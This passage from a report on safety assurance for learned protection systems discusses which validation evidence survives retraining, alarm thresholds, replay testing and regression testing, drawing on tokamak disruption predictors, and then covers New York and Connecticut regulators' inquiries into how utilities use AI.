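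### Which evidence survives retraining

When a model's weights change, the hazard analysis, the demand rate and the tests of sensors and breakers remain valid because they don't depend on the weights. Timing results usually remain valid too, if the network's structure, software and hardware stay the same. Error rates, proofs and explanations apply only to the old model.

The alarm threshold may also need to change when a model is retrained. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) describes a model that raises an alarm when its error in reconstructing the plasma signals exceeds a threshold. After the model is retrained on data from a new machine, its errors on later discharges fall, and the paper concludes that the threshold must change with the training data and operating conditions. With the old threshold, the retrained model might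 raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real disruptions.

Raw recordings from shadow operation can save much of the work of testing a new model. The old model's clean record doesn't apply to the new one, but engineers can replay the same 60 transformer-years through the new model and count its spurious trips. This requires continuous recordings that the developers haven't used for training, from a plant that hasn't changed much. At the storage rate calculated earlier for 48 signals, the recordings would fill about 2.3 million gigabytes, so an owner has to plan for storing them before the shadow period starts.

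A controller's own trips can distort the data used to train its successor. On the HL-3 tokamak, Yang and colleagues could not tell whether discharges that ended with mitigation had already shown signs of disruption, so they removed the last 200 ms of each one and treated the rest as normal. As a result, only the disruptions that the mitigation system missed added hazardous examples to the training data. Yang and colleagues call the use of data from mitigated discharges an open question.

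Regression tests run a new model on past events to check that it still handles correctly those that the old model did. The auditor should ask for a list of every event on which the decision changed, because totals may not reveal new errors. If the old and new models each miss three of 5,990 faults, their miss rates are the same, but the new model may miss three that the old one caught.

Passing a test on past events is weaker evidence when developers already know those events. Missing none of 40 past faults would support only a miss rate below about 7%, even if nobody had used those faults in training. Developers usually have used them, because past errors are the obvious material for retraining. The improvement from 14 false alarms to one at JET has a similar weakness, because some of those 14 had prompted the redesign. New events would give a fairer estimate.

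### New York's inquiry into utilities

According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to require utilities to report twice a year on how they use AI, with the first reports due within 60 days. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls the inquiry an audit, but it appears to have produced no published findings about oversight.

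Utility Dive reports that utilities must list every use of AI and disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The uses named so far include outage prediction, inspections and customer service, none of which trips equipment. But the order's definition of AI covers machine-based decisions that influence real environments, so it should include a learned relay.

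WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) describes a petition for more specific information in neighbouring Connecticut, where the attorney general and consumer counsel want details of each system, including its level of human oversight. For a learned relay, regulators could ask who arms it, who reviews its trips and who approves changes, since an answer such as "supervised by operators" would be of little use. They could also ask for the date of the last model or threshold change, because a utility could retrain a relay several times between half-yearly reports.
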